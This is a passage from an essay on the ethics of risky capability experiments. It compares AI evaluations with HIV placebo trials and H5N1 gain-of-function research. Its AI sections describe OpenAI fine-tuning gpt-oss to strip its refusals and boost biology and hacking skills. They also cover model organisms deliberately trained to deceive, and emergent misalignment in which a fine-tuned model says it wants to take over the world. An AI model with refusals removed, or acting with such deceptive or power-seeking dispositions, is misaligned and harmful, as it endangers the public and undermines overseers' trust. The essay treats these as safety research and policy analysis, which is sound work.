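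Including the column for harm after release in the net risk can also mislead. The fall from 10 to 4 is the trial's social value, so a reviewer who subtracted it from the risk and also used it to justify the remaining risk would count it twice. It is clearer to leave the column out and then ask whether the knowledge justifies the risk. Without the column, the trial's net risk is 3 compared with no testing and 2 compared with the safer test. It is still negative only in the comparison with another developer (3 − 5 = −2).

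### "Someone else will do it anyway"

That −2 depends on an assumption that people who make this argument often leave unstated, which is that running the trial would stop the other developer from running its own. Let *d* be the probability that it would. The first developer adds a harm of 3 and prevents an expected harm of 5*d*, so the net risk is

N = 3 − 5*d*

The trial makes outsiders safer only if *d* is above 0.6. A competitor that wants to know about its own model will probably run a trial whatever anyone else does, so *d* is likely to be much lower. It would be higher if companies shared a trial, and METR's article suggests that they could pool their money to pay for one.

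A more careful version of the argument uses marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that people should judge the release of a model's weights by how much risk it adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. An assessor starts with a specific threat, considers the existing risk and defences, and then looks for evidence that the model increases the risk. An uplift study's control group provides the same kind of baseline. Marginal risk is the right measure for a recipe that anyone can already find in a library.

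Marginal risk works less well as a measure for experiments. Another copy of a public recipe adds little risk, but a second accident can do as much damage as the first. If five developers each run a trial with an expected harm of 3 units from accidents, the total is 15, and no developer can call its own share negligible just because the other four are running trials too. Developers can therefore use marginal risk to justify some of the information that a study might leak, but hardly any of the risk that a model escapes during a test.

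The baseline changes over time, even for information. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justified releasing the weights of a coding model by comparing it with three open models. The new model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and the others solved between 7 and 11, so it was reasonable to claim that the model as tested added little risk, though Meta did not test whether a malicious user could make it more dangerous through further training. But one of the three models was Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta itself had released. A company can raise the baseline with one release and use it to justify the next. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total risk would rise by about 63%.

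A fixed baseline would make this drift visible. Gupta (2026) proposes a common framework for uplift studies that compares a model against public tools alone, and notes that differing baselines make existing results hard to compare. A comparison group with internet access but no AI shows how far AI has raised the risk overall, but few people who wanted to misuse biology in 2026 would avoid using AI. Researchers who also want to know what the newest model adds need another group with an older model, and the Mythos Preview trial included both comparison groups.

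Some developers have written the argument about rivals into their safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which the company has since rewritten, contained a similar exception, on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

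OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but the requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weaker than it looks, because it lets the most careless company set the standard and the others need only be a little safer. The requirement also can't justify a risky experiment, since a rival's careless release doesn't make it any safer to connect a hacking test to the internet.

The Mythos 5 system card makes the same kind of comparison. Anthropic conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights, but did not think this risk was higher than for other models on the market. This comparison covers only the chance of access, not the harm that could follow, and Anthropic thought the catastrophic risk from novel weapons was higher than for any previous model.

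### The HIV trials of the 1990s

Medical researchers have also argued about whether the baseline should be whatever care is available. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France found that giving zidovudine (AZT) to pregnant women with HIV, and then to their newborns, cut the proportion of infected infants from about 25% to 8%. The drug cost about $800 for each mother, far more than health services could afford in the countries where most infected women lived. Researchers therefore began testing shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and in most of these trials they gave the comparison group a placebo.

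The result of the net-risks test depends on what the placebo is compared with. Most of the women would have received no antiretroviral drugs outside the trials, and compared with that, the placebo posed no net risk. Compared with the full course of AZT, the placebo meant about 17 more infected infants in every 100 births, if the drug worked as well as it had in the first trial.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, criticized the placebo trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They argued that doctors already knew AZT worked, that the women lacked it for economic reasons, and that researchers should have compared the short course with an effective one. A Harvard group was already planning such a trial in Thailand. Lurie and Wolfe also warned that accepting a lower standard abroad gave sponsors an incentive to experiment on the people with the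 least access to health care.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control, defended the trials. They argued that poor countries needed to know whether a course they could afford was better than nothing. A comparison with the long course might have shown only that the short one was worse, leaving health ministries unsure whether it was worth buying. They also argued that placebo trials could give a clear answer sooner, and that women who received a placebo were no worse off than if they had not enrolled. In 1998 a placebo trial in Thailand found that a short course halved transmission, and sponsors then stopped using placebos in other trials.

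The defenders argued, with good scientific reason, that a control group should reflect what people would have without the new product. The same reasoning supports internet-only control groups in uplift studies. But a control group's scientific usefulness doesn't determine what researchers owe the people at risk. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2000 that "standard of care" can mean either what patients in a place actually receive or what experts judge they should receive. A developer that points to what its rivals do is using the first meaning.

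Wendler, Emanuel and Reidar Lie proposed a compromise in 2004. Researchers could provide less than the best care if the scientific question required it, the host community stood to benefit enough, and neither the participants nor the community would be worse off than without the research. Most experiments on dangerous AI capabilities would fail the last condition because they expose bystanders to a risk they would not otherwise face. An experiment could still meet the condition if it prevented a worse risk.

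A developer also has less excuse than the HIV researchers for taking the existing baseline as given, since it can usually afford a safer option and its conduct influences its rivals. According to METR, the wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The delay matters more than the cost, which is small for a frontier developer.

A reviewer should measure net risk against the best alternative the developer could carry out itself, such as a safer test or a later release. A rival's plans should count only if there is evidence that running the experiment would change them. Developers could object that this rule puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a careless rival may learn more, and sooner. That disadvantage is a good reason to share trials, but it doesn't make another trial any less risky for bystanders.

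## What happened when pathogen research was judged by risk and benefit?

Virologists have argued for more than a decade about gain-of-function research that makes pathogens more dangerous. They disagree about whether some of the riskiest experiments have safer alternatives and, if not, whether the knowledge is worth the risk. This research is the closest precedent for dangerous AI capability experiments. An accident is unlikely but could kill people worldwide who never enrolled in a study, and scientists disagree about how much good the experiments do.

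In 2012, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, published experiments in which they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus did not pass easily from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so, and critics asked what would happen if one of the new strains escaped.

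### Two thousand deaths a year, or 1.4 million

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) quantified the risk of such research, defining risk as probability times consequence. Its unit was the laboratory-year, which is one laboratory operating for one year at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels.

1. **Infection.** US laboratories that handled the government's list of dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at this level in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory-year.
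2. **Spread.** Models put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at between 5% and 60%.
3. **Pandemic.** Multiplying these figures gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year.
4. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If the new strain killed between 1% and 60% of those infected, the toll would be between 2 million and 1.4 billion.
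5. **Expected deaths.** The product is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

The figure of 2 million looks like a mistake. The lowest inputs in step 4 give about 17 million deaths, and the expected toll of 2,000 matches that number, so the error doesn't affect the result. A second set of records, from a US government institute that counted hours worked, gave a higher infection rate of about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, the expected toll ranged from 10,000 to more than 10 million deaths per worker-year.

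Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it could overstate or understate the risk. Laboratories that do this work often take extra precautions, and a strain that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States, and the calculation counts only deaths. The wide range hardly affects the decision, because even 2,000 expected deaths would need an extraordinary justification.

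Small annual risks also accumulate. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) calculated that ten laboratories working for a decade would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. If one in ten such infections spread widely, the programme would have about a 2% chance of causing a pandemic.

### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that these estimates ignored his laboratory's precautions. His staff handled the virus in airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals and had been vaccinated against H5N1. After any exposure, they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. After adjusting the calculation for each precaution, he concluded that a laboratory infection would spread to someone else far less often than once every 33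 billion years.

The table breaks down the gap between the two estimates. Fouchier counted infections per person, so the first row multiplies his rate by the ten people with access to his laboratory.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year before special precautions | 0.2% | 0.014% | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | No adjustment | At least ten times fewer infections | 10 times |
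| Vaccination | No adjustment | Prevents 65% of infections | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | Prevent 80% of infections | 5 times |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated, treated workers | No adjustment | 1% of the usual amount | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | One contact or none, not about 100 | 100 times |
| Adaptation to ferrets, not humans | No adjustment | Half as transmissible | 2 times |

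Together these make a roughly 40-million-fold difference. Even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's probability implies about 0.04 expected deaths per year of work.

The two factors of 100 and the factor of ten account for most of the gap. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures worked, and described the tenfold reduction as an assumption. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called that reduction arbitrary. They thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times, and only if somebody detected the infection in time. They also accused Fouchier of double counting, because many of the laboratories behind the 0.2% figure already vaccinated and treated their staff.

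Fouchier had started from a lower rate partly because none of the reported infections involved a virus. But no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% (three divided by 2,044), which is close to the rate he was trying to replace.

His calculation has a further weakness, which is that it multiplies the safeguards as if they failed independently. Both quarantine and prompt treatment depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can't reduce the spread by more than about ten times, however strict it is, and the same unnoticed cases also miss the drugs. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. No cabinet in the original laboratory could have protected the people who received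 it. (The layers of security around an AI model can fail together in the same way.)

Fouchier's point about ferrets is reasonable, but it lowers the estimated benefits of the research as well as the risks. In an example from Lipsitch and Inglesby, a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets are also dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of the original estimate, which is still very high, and public health officials who use the mutations as warning signs would be wrong three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued that animal models can teach researchers how transmission works, even if each result needs checking before anyone applies it to people. This is a good defence of the research as basic science, but a weaker defence of its value for spotting the next pandemic.

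He also pointed out that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That is true on either side's figures. But natural pandemics will happen whether or not a laboratory adds one, so the comparison helps his case only if the research makes them less deadly. A natural pandemic every 30 years means about a 3.3% chance each year. If natural and accidental pandemics are equally deadly, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate implies that a year of research in one laboratory must prevent between 0.3% and 3% of the deaths expected from natural pandemics in one year to offset its risk. On Fouchier's estimate, almost any benefit would be enough. Neither side could say how large the benefit was.

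Fouchier worked in the field and disclosed that he held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake in the outcome to direct the assessment, and left them to decide how much credit his precautions deserved.

### The Gryphon assessment

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess how dangerous and how useful gain-of-function experiments were. The firm's eight-month study, which Casagrande (2016) summarised in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

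Gryphon modelled an accident in three stages. First, it used fault trees, which trace how equipment failures and human mistakes combine, to estimate how often a virus would infect someone outside containment. A second model followed infections from person to person to see whether a local outbreak would die out, and a third simulated a global epidemic. Gryphon multiplied the three results to calculate the risk. Where the scientific literature lacked data, it interviewed laboratory staff, asking for example how often they ran ferret experiments. It also ran the accident model many times with different plausible inputs.

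The assessment measured how much more dangerous a modified virus was than the natural strain, partly because many of the alternative experiments use natural strains. In the terms of the net-risks test, this is a comparison with an available alternative. The main findings were specific:

- A flu strain that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. No other combination of traits would be as dangerous as the natural 1918 virus.
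- For bird flu, only greater transmissibility increased the risk.
- Greater transmissibility would also make the coronaviruses much riskier, but researchers had no animal model in which to produce it.

Gryphon studied each trait separately but warned that traits are often linked. The greatest danger came from a combination of traits, as it did with the components of OpenAI's July evaluation.

The firm had too little data to estimate the probability of theft or sabotage, so it worked out how often such acts would have to occur to matter as much as accidents. It found that one covert infection of a member of the public every 50 to 200 years would be enough. Thefts and similar acts had happened often enough for Casagrande to recommend giving security as much attention as safety.

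According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's full report implied a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this kind of US research would cause a global pandemic. This estimate is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, which gave a similar range for a single laboratory rather than the whole country. But it is far higher than Fouchier's. Even if the lower figure is divided among the 18 projects that NIH had identified as possibly relevant in 2014, each project would carry tens of thousands of times the risk he calculated.

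Gryphon handled benefits differently, by assessing them qualitatively. It collected every argument for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists who worked on vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance. It concluded, for example, that changing which animals a coronavirus could infect was "critical" for developing animal models of the disease, but that for some other purposes researchers could also use alternative approaches.

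The assessment most likely left out numbers for the benefits because there were no data on them comparable to laboratories' accident records, which are themselves incomplete. Nobody has recorded how many ferret experiments it takes to improve a vaccine, and whether an experiment saves any lives depends on later decisions by manufacturers and governments. Reviewers therefore had a probability for the risks but only a verbal description of the benefits. They could use the assessment to identify which experiments were riskiest and which had substitutes, but not to determine whether the benefits of a particular experiment outweighed its risks.

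Better data could have narrowed at least the dispute about risk. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Gryphon scientists Ritterson and Casagrande called for more basic research on biosafety.

### The Nuremberg Code without human subjects

Critics of the experiments also relied on the ethics of research on people. Lipsitch and Galvani cited the Nuremberg Code's conditions on alternative methods and proportionate risk. They argued that if these conditions protect volunteers, researchers have even more reason to meet them when an experiment endangers the public. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) made the argument in general terms in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*. They observed that people had treated accidental infections largely as a matter of occupational health, even when a laboratory leak could start a pandemic.

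Lipsitch and Galvani thought the ferret experiments failed the condition on alternative methods. Researchers could instead study single viral proteins, use viruses that cannot reproduce, or compare bird flu with seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. These methods are safer and often cheaper, so researchers can test many more variants. Testing many variants matters because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When other scientists put the mutations from the ferret experiments into more recent H5N1 strains, the viruses lost their affinity for human receptors. Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that fully understanding transmission would eventually require work with whole viruses, but they thought seasonal strains would be enough for much of that work.

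Some defenders replied that the most valuable result was proof that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals after only a few mutations, which no experiment on a single protein could have provided. CDC scientists also reported acting on the findings by sending teams to Cambodia after mutations from the ferret studies turned up in virus samples there. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US institute for infectious diseases, maintained that the researchers had worked properly and under the safest conditions.

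Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that only the disputed experiments could have supplied the proof. They doubted that the proof had changed anything, because some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine. They also saw no evidence that watching for the mutations had improved officials' decisions; the 2009 pandemic flu virus lacked one of the best-known warning signs.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an alternative. Under US rules at the time, reviewers asked whether a safer method could answer the same *scientific question*. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted reviewers to ask whether a safer method could produce the same *public health benefit*, which would let them compare a ferret experiment with work on a universal flu vaccine. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) made a similar criticism of the rules that followed.

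The broader question is better because the benefit is supposed to justify the risk, and researchers can make almost any experiment irreplaceable by defining its question narrowly enough. But a committee that sees one proposal at a time will find the broader question hard to answer. A funder such as NIH can compare the ferret study with the vaccine project because it could pay for either, while a review board usually can't make that comparison.

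NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis to accompany Gryphon's numbers. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, proposed eight considerations:

- the importance of the research question
- the balance of expected benefits and risks
- how far researchers have minimised the risks
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- whether the people who bear them also benefit and would receive compensation for harm
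- whether decisions reflect the public's values
- the quality of the evidence
- acceptance by other countries

Selgelid treated each of these as a matter of degree, not as a requirement that every study must meet. A study's overall position on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable would guide the decision. This avoids rejecting a very valuable study because of one modest failing, but it gives up the main strength of the Nuremberg conditions and component analysis, which is that a study can fail them. Two reviewers could agree on where an experiment lies on all eight scales and still disagree about whether to fund it.

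### From a funding pause to a prohibition

Flu researchers had first tried a voluntary pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced the 60-day pause in January 2012, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. They extended it and ended it after a year.

In October 2014, after a series of lapses with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to recommend a policy, and the work by Gryphon and Selgelid was meant to inform the board.

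As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts, the board recommended lifting the pause once a system of oversight was in place, and the Department of Health and Human Services lifted it in December 2017. The department's new framework set criteria for funding individual projects that would enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one likely to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious illness or death. The department weighed each project case by case, and outsiders could see little of the process. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) urged the government to make the reviews public.

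In 2024 the US government issued a single policy covering research on enhanced pathogens and other research that could be misused. The policy had little time to work before President Donald Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and to write new rules.

The result was the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, which replaced the 2017 and 2024 documents. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow:

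1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
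7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Borderline work, which "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes, goes through a longer process. The lead scientist and a committee at the institution carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is considering funding the project, they write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single independent review body for the whole government then makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and their fields must include biosafety, security, medicine and ethics. The body must make sure that the project stays outside the prohibited category, and it has no general power to approve a prohibited experiment, even if the benefits are large.

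If a project may have become the kind of research the rules cover, scientists must also stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's lists of concern. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make what the software designed. The prohibition also doesn't cover most privately funded work, and the government acknowledged that it would need new legislation to change that.

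### Did prohibition end the weighing?

Criticism came from both sides of the old debate. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter rules, thought the wording was so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. The same article reports that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the prohibited categories were broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer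 facilities and training instead.

Some of the uncertainty was supposed to be temporary. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days, until mid-October, to set up the review body and 120 days, until mid-November, to publish guidance (though elsewhere it gives 180 days). By early December neither appeared to be in place. The projects NIH has flagged remain paused until both are. In August NIH proposed a separate, broader biosafety policy, but it doesn't settle which experiments are prohibited.

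Over twelve years, the government went from pausing a few kinds of experiment, to weighing them one at a time, to prohibiting whole categories. This was partly because the estimates never converged. When qualified people disagree about the risk by a factor of 40 million and nobody can quantify the benefit, a committee that weighs the two can defend almost any decision. Under a prohibition, scientists at least know that some arguments about benefits will not succeed. Politics was another reason. The COVID-19 pandemic, which some people blamed on a laboratory, made the public much less tolerant of this research, and a new administration wrote the final rules.

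The prohibition still requires someone to estimate whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and whether serious harm could follow. Fouchier and Lipsitch could not agree on probabilities of this kind. Under a footnote, reviewers must also weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. Officials now do this weighing when they classify a project, so its benefits still affect whether it is prohibited.

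The categories also fit the evidence imperfectly. Gryphon found that adapting bird flu to mammals, without making it more transmissible, reduced the chance of an outbreak, and it considered changing the host range of coronaviruses critical for developing animal models. Yet a change of host range is one of the seven outcomes, so such work is prohibited unless officials decide that it could not cause serious harm. A narrower rule could have prohibited the combination Gryphon identified as the most dangerous in flu research, pandemic-level transmissibility with a death rate of 5% or more, and allowed much more research. But scientists can't measure the human death rate of a virus that has never infected anyone, so even under that rule somebody would have had to estimate it and somebody else would have had to check the estimate.

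## Is it ever justified to make a model more dangerous on purpose?

AI researchers sometimes give a model a dangerous property so they can study it, much as Fouchier and Kawaoka did with H5N1. They do this in three ways, and the comparison with gain-of-function research fits some much better than others.

Elicitation only reveals what a model can already do, so its nearest equivalent in virology is measuring how dangerous a natural strain is. Capability training makes a model better at a harmful task by giving it practice or knowledge. It is the closest match to the ferret experiments because it can produce something more dangerous than anything that existed before. Disposition training creates a model organism by giving a model a harmful tendency, such as lying to its users, without necessarily making it more capable.

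These practices overlap. A researcher who trains away a model's refusals changes its disposition to reveal its capability. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It identified a common interest in some tests for dangerous capabilities, but warned that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

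The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* used "gain-of-function" for any ability that no sane person would want an AI system to have. One commenter objected that all technology gives matter new functions, and that the danger of the new function is what matters. That seems right, so a reviewer has to look at the particular experiment.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

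In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its built-in refusals by fine-tuning it, meaning training it further. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model and whether the result would be more dangerous than models already available.

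They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger version of the model. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including WMDP, which its creators had published as a test. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

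The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. OpenAI had rated o3, one of its closed models, below High. The tuned model beat o3 by one point on one in-house test and did worse on the rest. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model, with web access. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

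The hacking scores hardly changed. The tuned model still scored below o3 on every test, and no model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues thought there was little to gain because the original model had never refused these tasks and mostly failed them through poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to publicly available biological capabilities but would not significantly advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

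Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison was uneven. A model that matched the tuned gpt-oss without this training was probably at least as capable, but where gpt-oss was slightly ahead, the extra training may be the only reason. The study may also have missed the worst case, because its datasets were fairly small and its tools simple. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing open models, but concludes that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

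Before OpenAI applied the method to gpt-oss, METR reviewed it using a draft and early results on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask whether it should release gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI, which had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft.

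Even so, the review improved the experiment. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One was to train the model on tasks more like ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so the result could have determined whether a model counted as High. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

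METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. It considered the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

### Models trained to misbehave

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made the case for model organisms in 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A model that is good at deception will also be good at hiding it, so researchers learn little by examining models that may or may not be deceptive. They need models they know to be deceptive because they trained them to be. They can then vary the training to see what causes the trait, and test methods of detecting or removing it. Hubinger and colleagues also hoped that convincing demonstrations would help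 companies and governments agree on precautions, as evidence of damage to the ozone layer had. If the trait proved hard to produce even on purpose, that would be reassuring.

They acknowledged that such work builds models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. They replied that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm, and that researchers would fine-tune existing models and keep the results private. They also advised doing the work early, on the smallest models that could show the failure. The claim about weakness no longer holds, because after the break-ins of 2026 nobody can assume that a frontier model with a harmful disposition would be too weak to act on it. The advice to use small models holds up better.

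Emergent misalignment is a well-studied example. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying it wanted to take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of harmful answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

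Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early would have prevented the misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the coding skill.

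Other results cast doubt on what such experiments measure. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes a model fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. By the usual scoring method, 54 of the model's 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, compared with 4% in an earlier study that used malicious code. A model organism studied without a control fine-tuned on harmless data may therefore show only that fine-tuning makes models less reliable.

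### Four conditions

The clinical tests suggest four conditions for making a model more dangerous. They are a new adaptation, and no developer has adopted them:

1. The answer could change a decision that somebody has to make.
2. No safer route, such as a smaller model, would answer the question well enough.
3. The researchers contain the model while it exists, then dispose of the weights and anything else that would make it easy to rebuild.
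4. The remaining risk to everyone exposed is in proportion to the knowledge.

The gpt-oss study concerned a real decision that OpenAI could not reverse. But OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell which scores would have stopped the release. A reviewer should have required OpenAI to commit to a threshold before the training began and to show it to someone outside the company. The research on emergent misalignment does not need such a commitment, because anyone who fine-tunes a model has to decide when to stop.

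A smaller model could not have replaced gpt-oss, because the question was how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become. OpenAI could still limit the danger by training in stages. Wallace and colleagues report that removing refusals and adding the browser produced most of the gain in biology. If a model reaches High after those steps, the developer has answered the question and need not add specialist training. Because gpt-oss did not reach High, the specialist training was justified. Its small effect was useful evidence that attackers would gain little from it.

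Small models can stand in for large ones in some research on dispositions, but researchers have to check that the substitution works. Training on insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Yet Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which a 32-billion-parameter model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code and a rate of about 42% after training on medical data, so researchers who want a small model organism may only need different data. A small model's misalignment may also be too shallow to make it a good substitute. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model became misaligned but returned to normal within 40 corrective training examples. A remedy that works on such a model might fail on one whose misalignment is harder to reverse.

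Containment is harder than it sounds because training creates so many copies. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that developers usually train a frontier model on many machines at once and save numerous checkpoints, which are copies from different stages of training. If each of *c* copies has a small probability *p* of leaking in any month, and the researchers keep them for *t* months, the chance of a leak is roughly

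*c* × *p* × *t*

Keeping two copies for one month would then be 120 times safer than keeping 20 copies for a year. The difference would be smaller if the copies were on the same system, because a thief who got in could take them all at once. But deleting a model takes less effort than most precautions, and researchers who need it again can often rebuild it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes making misaligned models on a single graphics processor in 20 to 75 minutes each.

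Deleting the weights is not enough, because a thief with the training data could rebuild the model just as quickly. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Those datasets might therefore be more useful to an attacker than the tuned model. Wallace and colleagues did not release the tuned weights and described their procedure only in outline. They don't mention deleting anything in their statement on responsible disclosure.

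The remaining risk looks small in hindsight. The tuned model was roughly as capable as o3, and once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, a well-funded attacker could have made something similar. But OpenAI didn't know this when it started. If the training had produced a High model, OpenAI would presumably have withheld gpt-oss, and the tuned copy would have been a dangerous model that had no refusals and that outsiders couldn't make themselves. Researchers should therefore choose containment that suits the result they fear, even if they don't expect it.

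That matters more now than in 2025, when Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, according to the technology news site The Next Web. Anyone who fine-tuned a model like that for hacking would be making an already dangerous model more dangerous. The gpt-oss study meets the four conditions reasonably well, except for the secret threshold, but this doesn't justify repeating it on every later model with the same precautions.

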